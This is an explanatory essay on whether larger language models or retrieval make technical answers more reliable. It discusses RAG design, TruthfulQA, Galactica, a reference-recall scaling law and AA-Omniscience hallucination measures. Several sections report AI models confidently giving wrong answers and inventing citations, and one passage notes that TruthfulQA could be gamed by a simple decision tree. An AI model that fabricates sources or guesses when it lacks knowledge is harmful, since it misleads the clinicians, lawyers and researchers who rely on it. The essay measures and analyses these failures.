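# Larger language models or retrieval: which makes technical question answering reliable?

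## The question, the argument and the terms

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numerical values behind each prediction. The number of parameters, called the parameter count, is the usual measure of a model's size. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists now ask such models technical questions, and researchers disagree about what makes the answers dependable. Some rely mainly on scaling, which means increasing a model's parameter count, training data and training compute. Others rely mainly on retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them.

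A drug dose shows the difference between answering closed-book, meaning without search or supplied documents, and answering with retrieval. For adults with uncomplicated gonorrhoea, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, recommended one 500 mg injection of the antibiotic ceftriaxone in *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020* (St. Cyr, Barbee and colleagues, 2020). According to the same paper, the agency's 2010 recommendation was 250 mg of ceftriaxone together with 1 g of azithromycin by mouth. A closed-book model may draw on training text from both periods and could give either dose with equal fluency. A system with retrieval can find the current dose on CDC's page *Gonorrhea / Adolescents and Adults*. It can also find there that patients who weigh 150 kg or more need 1 g, a condition that an answer from memory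 could easily omit.

Retrieval can also fail here. Two new oral drugs, zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, are now available, and a search could return little more than an announcement of them. The NYC Health Department's *New Gonorrhea Treatment Options* keeps the 500 mg injection as first-line treatment and reserves the new drugs for people with few or no other options, so retrieving a recent document about gonorrhea may still lead to the wrong prescription.

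*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* measured the same contrast for hepatitis B. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. They gave the cases to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a few days after the 2024 guideline came out, and seven physicians judged the answers. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% when GPT-4 answered alone and 91% when it had access to the guideline. The model was the same, so the document accounts for the difference. But five cases are few, and the conditions were about as favourable to retrieval as they could be, because the guideline was too new to be in the training data and the researchers supplied the right document themselves.

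### What parameters hold and how retrieval works

A language model stores what it learns in training across its parameters, not as a list of facts. Each passage slightly changes many parameters, and a fact that recurs in many passages leaves a stronger trace than a long-tail fact, which appears in few training documents. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its parameters alone, and its extent depends on the model's size and on how often a topic appears in the training text. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write closed-book answering as y = f_θ(x), where the answer y depends only on the question x and the parameters θ.

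Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model a second input. A retriever searches an index and returns text z, and the model computes y = f_θ(x, z).

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document in the datastore, the collection that the system searches, into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. If a drug's dose falls in one chunk and the footnote about body weight in the next, the system may later find one without the other. The software then builds an index of the chunks. A term-based index records which words each chunk contains and how often. An embedding index stores a long list of numbers for each chunk. A neural network computes these lists from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

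When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the closest chunks. Term matching is good at finding exact strings such as a drug name or an error code, while embeddings can connect "kidney failure" with "renal impairment". Many systems run both searches and pass the results to a ranking model, which reads the question and each chunk together and scores how well they match. The software then pastes the best few chunks, each with a label, into the language model's input. The model writes its answer from that input and attaches the labels as citations. The aim is grounding, which means that an identifiable source supports each statement. Nothing in the mechanism enforces this, because the model still generates text by prediction and can cite a chunk while stating something that came from its parameters.

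Agentic search replaces the single pass with a loop. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again with better terms, opens a full document or answers. This suits questions where the right search terms only become clear during the search, though an early mistake can misdirect later steps. Long inputs are another way to avoid the chunking problem, because a developer can insert a whole guideline. The system still has to select that guideline from the datastore, and the model has to find the relevant line in it. Asai and colleagues also point to the computation required, because the model processes the inserted text again for every question.

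### Four measures of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least four things. Correctness means that the answer is true. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, which a reliable system does when it lacks the answer. Source support means that the cited document exists and backs the statement. Currency means that the answer reflects the current guideline, statute or software version.

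A system can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One that refused to answer any question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. An answer can also reproduce its source faithfully when the source is wrong. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) shows how widely one model's scores can differ. On 6,632 safety-critical recommendations from clinical guidelines, GPT-5 detected the relevant content in 86.87% of cases and adhered to the recommendation in 61.25%, but it identified the guideline by title in only 27.67%, so a doctor who wanted to check the advice would often not have known which guideline to consult.

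Currency is hard to test because a new guideline may repeat older advice. On the same benchmark, models followed some recommendations from guidelines that appeared after the models' release, because earlier literature already contained similar advice. A useful test item therefore needs a recommendation that changed. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) looks for such items by comparing successive guidelines and scoring whether they give conflicting advice on the same clinical decision. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) also varies what the model sees. In one condition the model gets only the clinical topic. In another it also gets the old recommendation with its year. In the last it gets the old recommendation and the supporting text of the new guideline. That text serves as an oracle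 passage, which is a passage known to contain the answer and supplied to test whether a model can use it, so a failed search cannot explain a wrong answer in this condition.

### The argument for retrieval and the reply to it

The case for retrieval rests on four premises.

1. *Parameters store rare facts poorly.* Expert questions are often about rare facts. Asai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models struggled with long-tail facts and scaling brought only minor improvement.

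2. *Parameters go out of date.* Training stops at some point and the world does not. Further training is expensive and can damage what the model already does well, whereas the owner of a datastore can replace a superseded guideline in minutes.

3. *A reader cannot check an answer that has no source.* Even a correct answer then has to be taken on trust, or looked up again from scratch.

4. *Size does not teach a model to admit ignorance.* Training on prediction rewards a plausible continuation, and a larger model may simply produce more plausible ones.

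Defenders of retrieval conclude from these that work on good sources improves reliability more than work on adding parameters. Asai and colleagues add that on knowledge-intensive question answering, models with retrieval have outperformed purely parametric models that have orders of magnitude more parameters.

The premise about ignorance supports the conclusion less than it seems to. An empty search result is a good reason to abstain, but a model has to learn to do so, and a small model with a search tool may instead answer from its parameters, just as a large one would. There is also evidence that the problem lies in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the initial training on text, but less well after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. *TruthRL*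 (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more truthful. With no change in size, the model reached a level comparable with GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 on four knowledge-intensive benchmarks.

Defenders of scaling reply that larger models do store more, which Asai and colleagues accept, and that retrieval still leaves part of the difficulty to the model. The model in a RAG system has to notice when a passage is obsolete, concerns children when the patient is an adult, or conflicts with another passage. Asai and colleagues themselves report that models with retrieved text still make unsupported statements, get distracted by irrelevant passages and have trouble combining several. If better models make fewer of these mistakes, retrieval gains from scaling too. Many expert questions also have no answer in any document.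 A reference work may give the rule for adjusting a dose to kidney function, but someone still has to apply it to a particular patient.

So the disagreement depends on two facts: how often the answer to a real technical question is written somewhere a search can find it, and how much a model's size affects how well it uses a good passage.

### How the dispute developed

An early version of the argument was about search engines. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) called language models "dilettantes" because they produce fluent answers but cannot point to the documents behind them. Unlike RAG, their proposal was to abolish the separate index and train a single model to learn the links between words and document identifiers as well as the links between words. Such a model would answer a question about the health effects of red wine in coherent prose and cite sources from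 its own parameters. They therefore agreed that an answer needs a source, but not that the source must sit outside the model. How to add new documents to such a model was one of the problems they left open.

Shah and Bender (2022) argued in *Situating Search* that the proposal was flawed both technically and in its view of why people search. They said that a language model learns the form of language without access to meaning, and that nothing in the design would reliably link the generated text to the document it cites. Their sweeping claim that such models do no reasoning is hard to reconcile with today's systems, but their point about citations does not depend on it. Their other objection concerned the user. Someone in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not know that the right number depends on their insurer or hospital. A list of search results at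 least shows the names of the organisations, whereas a single generated answer would probably give one number without saying whom it serves. RAG partly addresses the citation problem, because the passage is in the input before the model writes. It helps much less with the advice nurse problem, because a RAG answer also combines several sources into one text.

Meanwhile, two experiments had measured the effect of size alone. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to imitation, because a model that has learned its training text better also repeats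 the popular errors in it better. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which supports the explanation. However, the results for OpenAI's GPT-3 under its standard prompt need careful interpretation.

| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
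| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

This measure counts "I don't know" and true but irrelevant replies as truthful, so the smallest GPT-3 model scored higher partly because it said less. The largest model had a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative. It gave informative answers to these questions more often, but most of them were false.

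Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with 2 to 137 billion parameters, gave a similar result for grounding. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, took the responses that made claims about the world and measured the share that authoritative sources could support. This share, called groundedness, rose with model size but stayed far below what people with a search tool achieved. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to check its drafts by search. In one conversation, the draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, which is implausible given their dates. The model searched, found no support, and replaced the claim with one it could link to a museum page. This loop, which allowed up to four queries in the example, is an early form of agentic search. The fine-tuned system reached 73.2% groundedness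 and cited its sources in 65% of the responses that needed citations. The fine-tuning added new training examples as well as the search tool, so these figures do not show how much search alone contributed.

By 2024 Asai and colleagues were arguing that models with retrieval should replace purely parametric ones. They conceded that retrieval had so far succeeded mainly in question answering, and that pasting retrieved text into the input of a model never trained to use it connects the text and the model only shallowly.

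TruthfulQA's finding that larger models are less truthful has not held up as a general law. Later models tested by outside groups showed truthfulness rising again at the largest sizes, but so slowly that Lin and colleagues judged retrieval, prompting and fine-tuning to be more efficient than scaling. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark but improved greatly after post-training. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that the inverse trend no longer appears even in base models. Base models still do substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, so post-training explains a good part of the gain. The scores call for some caution, because TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision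 tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A redesigned version gave very similar results for the models tested, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the old finding with the new ones. Across 63 base models, truthfulness scores tended to fall as reasoning scores rose among small models, but to rise with reasoning scores among large ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters across model families, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no falling phase. The most striking correlation comes from only eight models of one family, but the wide range of turning points is reason enough to distrust parameter count as a guide to truthfulness when training differs.

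### What a comparison varies

The same difficulty affects most comparisons between commercial products. *User Beware* tested six of them on dosing questions about patients with kidney impairment. Agreement with the primary literature ranged from 94.3% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians, to 27.9% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's Claude agreed with the literature in 69.3% of cases but with Lexicomp, a standard drug reference, in only 27.7%, so measured correctness depended on which reference was used. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommended daily dose by an average of 50% for the most consistent product and 469% for the least consistent.

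A hospital could use such figures to choose a tool, but they are little help in judging the effect of retrieval or model size. The products may differ in the underlying model, in whether and where they search, in their built-in instructions, and in how much extra reasoning they do at answer time (how long they work through a problem before replying). To measure the effect of the sources, an experiment has to give the same model the same questions with and without them, as the hepatitis study did. Measuring the effect of size requires giving models of different sizes the same passages and keeping their training as similar as possible.

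## Recalling scientific references from memory: what model size buys

Scholarly references are a good test of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, because a model can rarely work out a paper's authors, year and journal by reasoning, and anyone can look up whether the paper exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models, without search, for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups, each ranging from broad to narrow. One group ranged from education, with 5.9 million works in the bibliographic database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The prompt asked for exactly ten items and forbade commentary, so it did not allow a model to give fewer, even if it knew only three.

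### Scoring the references

A program called SourceVerify searched OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for each reference, then compared the fields one by one. Title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, authors 0.20, and year and venue 0.15 each. A match counts as 1, a partial match as 0.5 or 0.75, an unconfirmed field as 0, and a contradiction as −1. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields present, with a minimum of zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier scores 0.60. A separate language model, Kimi K2, judged whether the work was relevant to the topic (1, 0.5 or 0). The quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance.

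Four human reviewers checked 288 of the references, and the program agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. All 17 disagreements concerned real papers that the program had failed to confirm, so in this sample it never passed an invented reference as genuine. This check matters more than usual because Smith co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors carried it out, and Smith's ratings did not count towards the result. The relevance scores are less reliable, because human raters and Kimi K2 often disagreed on whether a work was fully or partly relevant, though they nearly always agreed on whether it was relevant at all. Changing the weight given to "partly relevant" ratings hardly altered the ranking of the models.

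### The recall law

Smith and colleagues summarise the results in one formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the parameter count in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The researchers had no access to any of the models' training data, so they used S as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in it. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted three constants to the data: α = 1.48 is the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters, β = 0.46 is the effect of a tenfold increase in literature, and γ = −5.19 sets the starting level.

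The fit uses 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word and range from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and literature on the topic adds 18 points. Within single model families, the formula explains 74–94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models.

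Much of the remaining variance probably comes from training. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.607 and the newer Llama 3.3 scored 0.446. At 8 billion, Llama 3.1 scored 0.322 and Qwen3, from another developer, scored only 0.054. Extra reasoning at answer time did not reliably substitute for stored knowledge. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score to 0.107 but lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

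Bojie Li (2026) suggests in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training cannot fully replace size for recalling obscure facts. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. For some, the model must name a little-known computer scientist's research field and one real piece of that person's work. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although reasoning at a given size has improved quickly.

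This strongly supports the view that models need more parameters to store more facts. However, the effect of size looks larger than it should, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This removed some of the cases where size did not help. Training may also matter, since Li estimates that models with the same score can differ about threefold in size in either direction.

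Both studies also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each word. Mixture-of-experts models also followed the trend in Smith and colleagues' data when plotted by total parameters. How much a model stores therefore seems to depend on all its parameters, including those inactive at any moment.

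Larger models can also recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why size and frequency might combine in this way

The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more facts than it has dimensions. Each fact corresponds to a direction in a space of N dimensions. The model could read out one fact without interference from the rest if all the directions were at right angles, but that would require at least as many dimensions as facts. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap, and retrieving one fact also picks up a little of many others. For random directions the typical overlap is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Recall succeeds when the fact's signal is stronger than this interference. More parameters reduce the interference by providing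 more dimensions, and more mentions of the fact in the training text strengthen its signal.

Earlier research on the internals of language models supports superposition, but deriving the formula from it requires several assumptions. Smith and colleagues assume that signal strength grows as a power of a fact's frequency, that N grows as a power of P, and that the frequency of individual facts grows as a power of S. They also assume Zipf's law, by which the frequency of an item falls as a power of its rank, and they checked this assumption on OpenAlex. Under these assumptions, the share of facts that a model can recall is proportional to Pᵃ × Sᵇ for some exponents a and b. Taking the logarithm turns this product into the sum inside the brackets. The sigmoid is there only to keep the score between 0 and 1.

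The researchers acknowledge that the data cannot test the three power laws separately. The data are consistent with the sigmoid but do not rule out other curves. S is an awkward measure because a topic with more papers gets more mentions but also has more papers to remember. The researchers did not vary the training data, so the law describes a correlation. It can be useful for prediction even if the explanation based on overlapping directions is wrong.

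### What a rare topic costs

The sigmoid is nearly straight in the middle of its range, so it is simpler to describe the effects there as slopes. Quality rose by 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama family, and by 0.080 for every tenfold increase in the amount of literature on a topic across families.

OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change and 1,406 on climate-smart agriculture for smallholders, a difference of roughly three tenfold steps. Quality should therefore be 3 × 0.080 = 0.24 lower on the narrower topic. Making up that loss takes 0.24 / 0.224 = 1.07 tenfold steps in model size, or about 12 times the parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters would need about 95 billion to cite work on the narrower topic as well as it already cites work on climate change. The factor of 12 is rough, because the two slopes come from different sets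 of models. The sigmoid's coefficients give 3 × 0.46 / 1.48 = 0.93 steps, or about 8.6 times the parameters.

The straight line fits poorly at both ends. According to the sigmoid, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality from 0.50 to 0.81, but only from 0.05 to 0.19 or from 0.90 to 0.98. Models near the bottom of the curve make odd errors. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B produced an author called Smith for all 24 topics. Higher on the curve, the typical error is a real paper with a wrong detail, which is harder to spot.

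The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the fitted models and at least twenty times the size of the largest model they tested.

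### Earlier work on rare facts

The first evidence that frequency matters came from simpler questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents in several models' training data that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, which is better evidence of cause than Smith and colleagues could offer.

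For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy also rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Both estimates are poor forecasts because they lie at least three orders of magnitude beyond the last data point, but the trend does show how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose with size.

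With an oracle passage, the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer, the models became much more accurate, and the gain was largest for rare facts. Questions about rare facts, normally harder, became easier than questions about common ones, since they tend to be simple once the text is at hand. With passages from an ordinary term-based search, the models still beat their closed-book results at every level of rarity. The search was slightly worse at finding passages on rare facts, so retrieval does not completely remove the difficulty with them.

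Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found limits to both model size and retrieval. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions on people, places and works, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 on the same questions. But across the whole set, adding a retrieved paragraph turned 10% of GPT-3's answers from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. In most of the harmful cases, the paragraph did not contain the answer. GPT-3 did best when the system retrieved text only for less popular subjects, which suggests that models with better memory should use search more selectively.

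The nearly flat results for the rarest questions may lie at the bottom of the sigmoid, where even a large increase in model size adds little. If so, they don't contradict Smith and colleagues' steady gains.

This doesn't mean that small models have run out of storage capacity. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), models trained on invented biographies stored up to about two bits per parameter.

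A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each invented birth date has 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits, or about eight parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at this rate of two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

The rate depends on repetition, though. The models stored two bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, and one bit after 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special label, similar to a domain name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A developer can therefore improve recall without adding parameters by choosing and labelling data well, but only for facts that the training text includes often enough.

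### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a public test of the case for storing scientific knowledge in a model's parameters. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wanted a language model to replace storing and searching scientific documents. They trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on a selected collection that included 48 million papers, and put special markers around citations so that the models learned to predict which paper belonged at a given point.

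In three tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset, do the same for concepts from other fields, and fill in missing citations in real papers. The table gives the share of correct answers, with two conventional search systems for comparison.

| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Citations in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
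| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Term-based search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Embedding search, fine-tuned | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Larger models did better on every test, and the largest clearly beat both search systems. But even that model chose the wrong paper for almost two thirds of the missing citations. A model that writes citations from memory can also cite a paper that doesn't exist, whereas a search system returns a real paper from its index even when it picks the wrong one.

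Galactica's public demo credited real researchers with papers that did not exist, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and said the results were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Two academics who tested it wrote in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that it used the right technical terms but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days.

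The Galactica episode is weaker evidence against large models than its reputation suggests. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica invented less than other models of the time, and that people had expected a product, while Meta had meant to show research. Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, blamed the launch in a comment that Simon Willison (2023) reposted, saying that an overstretched team of eight had released a "demo of a base model without checks". Taylor and colleagues had written in the paper that the model still favoured popular papers, that it probably needed additions before serious use, and that retrieval had a place for fine-grained knowledge.

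### What the law implies for each side

The gains from scaling are large and fairly predictable. By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.50 on topics with about 220,000 works, roughly the size of the literature on environmental science. A model with 405 billion parameters reaches it at about 800 works, roughly the size of the literature on small local electricity grids. Larger models can therefore recall references on many specialised topics, and a person who asks about a well-covered one may not need search.

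However, a quality score of 0.50 is no use to someone writing a bibliography. According to the formula, a model would need more than 5 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on voter turnout, a topic with some 10,000 works. Retrieval seems to need far fewer resources here, because adding a paper to a datastore takes the same work whether ten people have cited it or ten thousand. The formula alone cannot establish that advantage, since Smith and colleagues gave none of their models a search tool. The evidence for it comes from the oracle and search experiments of Kandpal and colleagues, which used short factual questions and much weaker models than those of 2026.

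References are also unusually hard to remember and unusually easy to look up. The finding that bed nets reduce malaria appears in thousands of documents, but the volume and year of one trial appear in few, so a model may well state the finding correctly and still get the citation wrong. Smith and colleagues tested only references, in English, so it remains open whether recall of other kinds of expert knowledge changes with model size in the same way.

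## Expert questions without search: knowing more and admitting ignorance

Smith and colleagues required ten references on every topic, so their results show how much a model can recall but not whether it can tell when it has nothing left to recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, measured both in *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025). They used 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics.

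Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Another asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies the delete operator to super.prop. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then rewrote or dropped those that were ambiguous or depended on details of the source, such as the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard, so low scores partly reflect the selection. The set is a poor test of recent knowledge, because fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first made public in 2025.

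The model is prompted to give only the answer, and to make clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty counts as not attempted.

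### Accuracy, AA hallucination rate and net score

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

AA hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures parametric knowledge. A low AA hallucination rate means that a model usually abstains or gets close when it fails to produce the right answer. The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the original paper, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8.

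In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that most models could already answer, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new set. Even so, the best accuracy rose from 39% at launch to 68% on version 1.1, a large gain in closed-book knowledge within a year.

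The leading models reach their net scores in very different ways. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or was partially correct on the other 10%. Its AA hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully correct, is therefore 22 / 32, or about 69%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 65% to 73%.

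Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and an AA hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy, the share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − A), so A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, which gives A = 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
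| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Roughly one in four of Fable 5.1's replies is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest AA hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so its score is at most Fable 5.1's 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy is at most about 48%. Argon therefore answers far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but almost never gives a wrong answer.

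### What parameter count predicts

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Jackson and colleagues examined size only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found a clear positive association between size and accuracy in law, health and programming, similar to Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more references. However, the models in Jackson and colleagues' study differ widely in training, and the association gives no slope to compare with the recall law.

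Size did not have the same relation to the AA hallucination rate, as larger models did not consistently guess less. Parameter count alone also predicted the net score poorly. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 led the open models on accuracy. But Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less, with an AA hallucination rate of 51%.

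How often a model guesses can affect its net score more than how much it knows. A model with 30% accuracy and a 90% AA hallucination rate answers 63% of the questions wrongly, so its net score is −33. If its developer cuts the hallucination rate to 30%, wrong answers fall to 21% and the net score rises to 9, although the model has learned no new facts. To gain the same 42 points while guessing at the old rate, the model would have to raise its accuracy by about 22 percentage points. In Smith and colleagues' test of references, a gain of that size took roughly ten times as many parameters.

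The commercial models at launch also varied widely. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and an AA hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of its responses were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, had only 16% accuracy but a hallucination rate of 26%, and its net score was higher than GPT-5's. When Haiku didn't answer correctly, it was more likely to decline to answer, which a user can see, than to give a wrong answer. Its low accuracy still means that it isn't the better source of expert knowledge.

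### Shrimpton's case against bigger models

Oliver Shrimpton's June 2026 blog post, *Bigger models are not the way*, uses the benchmark to argue that developers should stop making models larger. It compares two open-weight Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had an AA hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had a rate of 28%. Shrimpton concludes that very large models never learned to say "I don't know" because of their size, and warns that further scaling will often make them worse.

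He correctly describes the measure as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. But he then uses it to judge how truthful the models are overall, which it is unsuitable for because it leaves out every correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another of his examples, had a rate of 86%, but it also had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in April 2026, at 57%. It was therefore wrong on about 0.86 × 43% = 37% of all questions, which is poor but far below 86%.

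The rate can rise, making a model look worse, even when the model answers more questions correctly and makes no more errors. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20 / 60, or 33%. If it then correctly answers 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it has 60 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, and its rate rises to 20 / 40, or 50%.

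The gap between DeepSeek and GLM, however, is so wide that counting correct answers probably doesn't reverse the ranking. If GLM-5.2 answered only 25% of the questions correctly, its 28% rate would give it a net score of 4. DeepSeek, with its 94% rate, would need about 51% accuracy to match that. Under the recall law, doubling the parameters would add only about seven points, at least for references. GLM-5.2 was therefore very likely the more reliable of the two on these questions.

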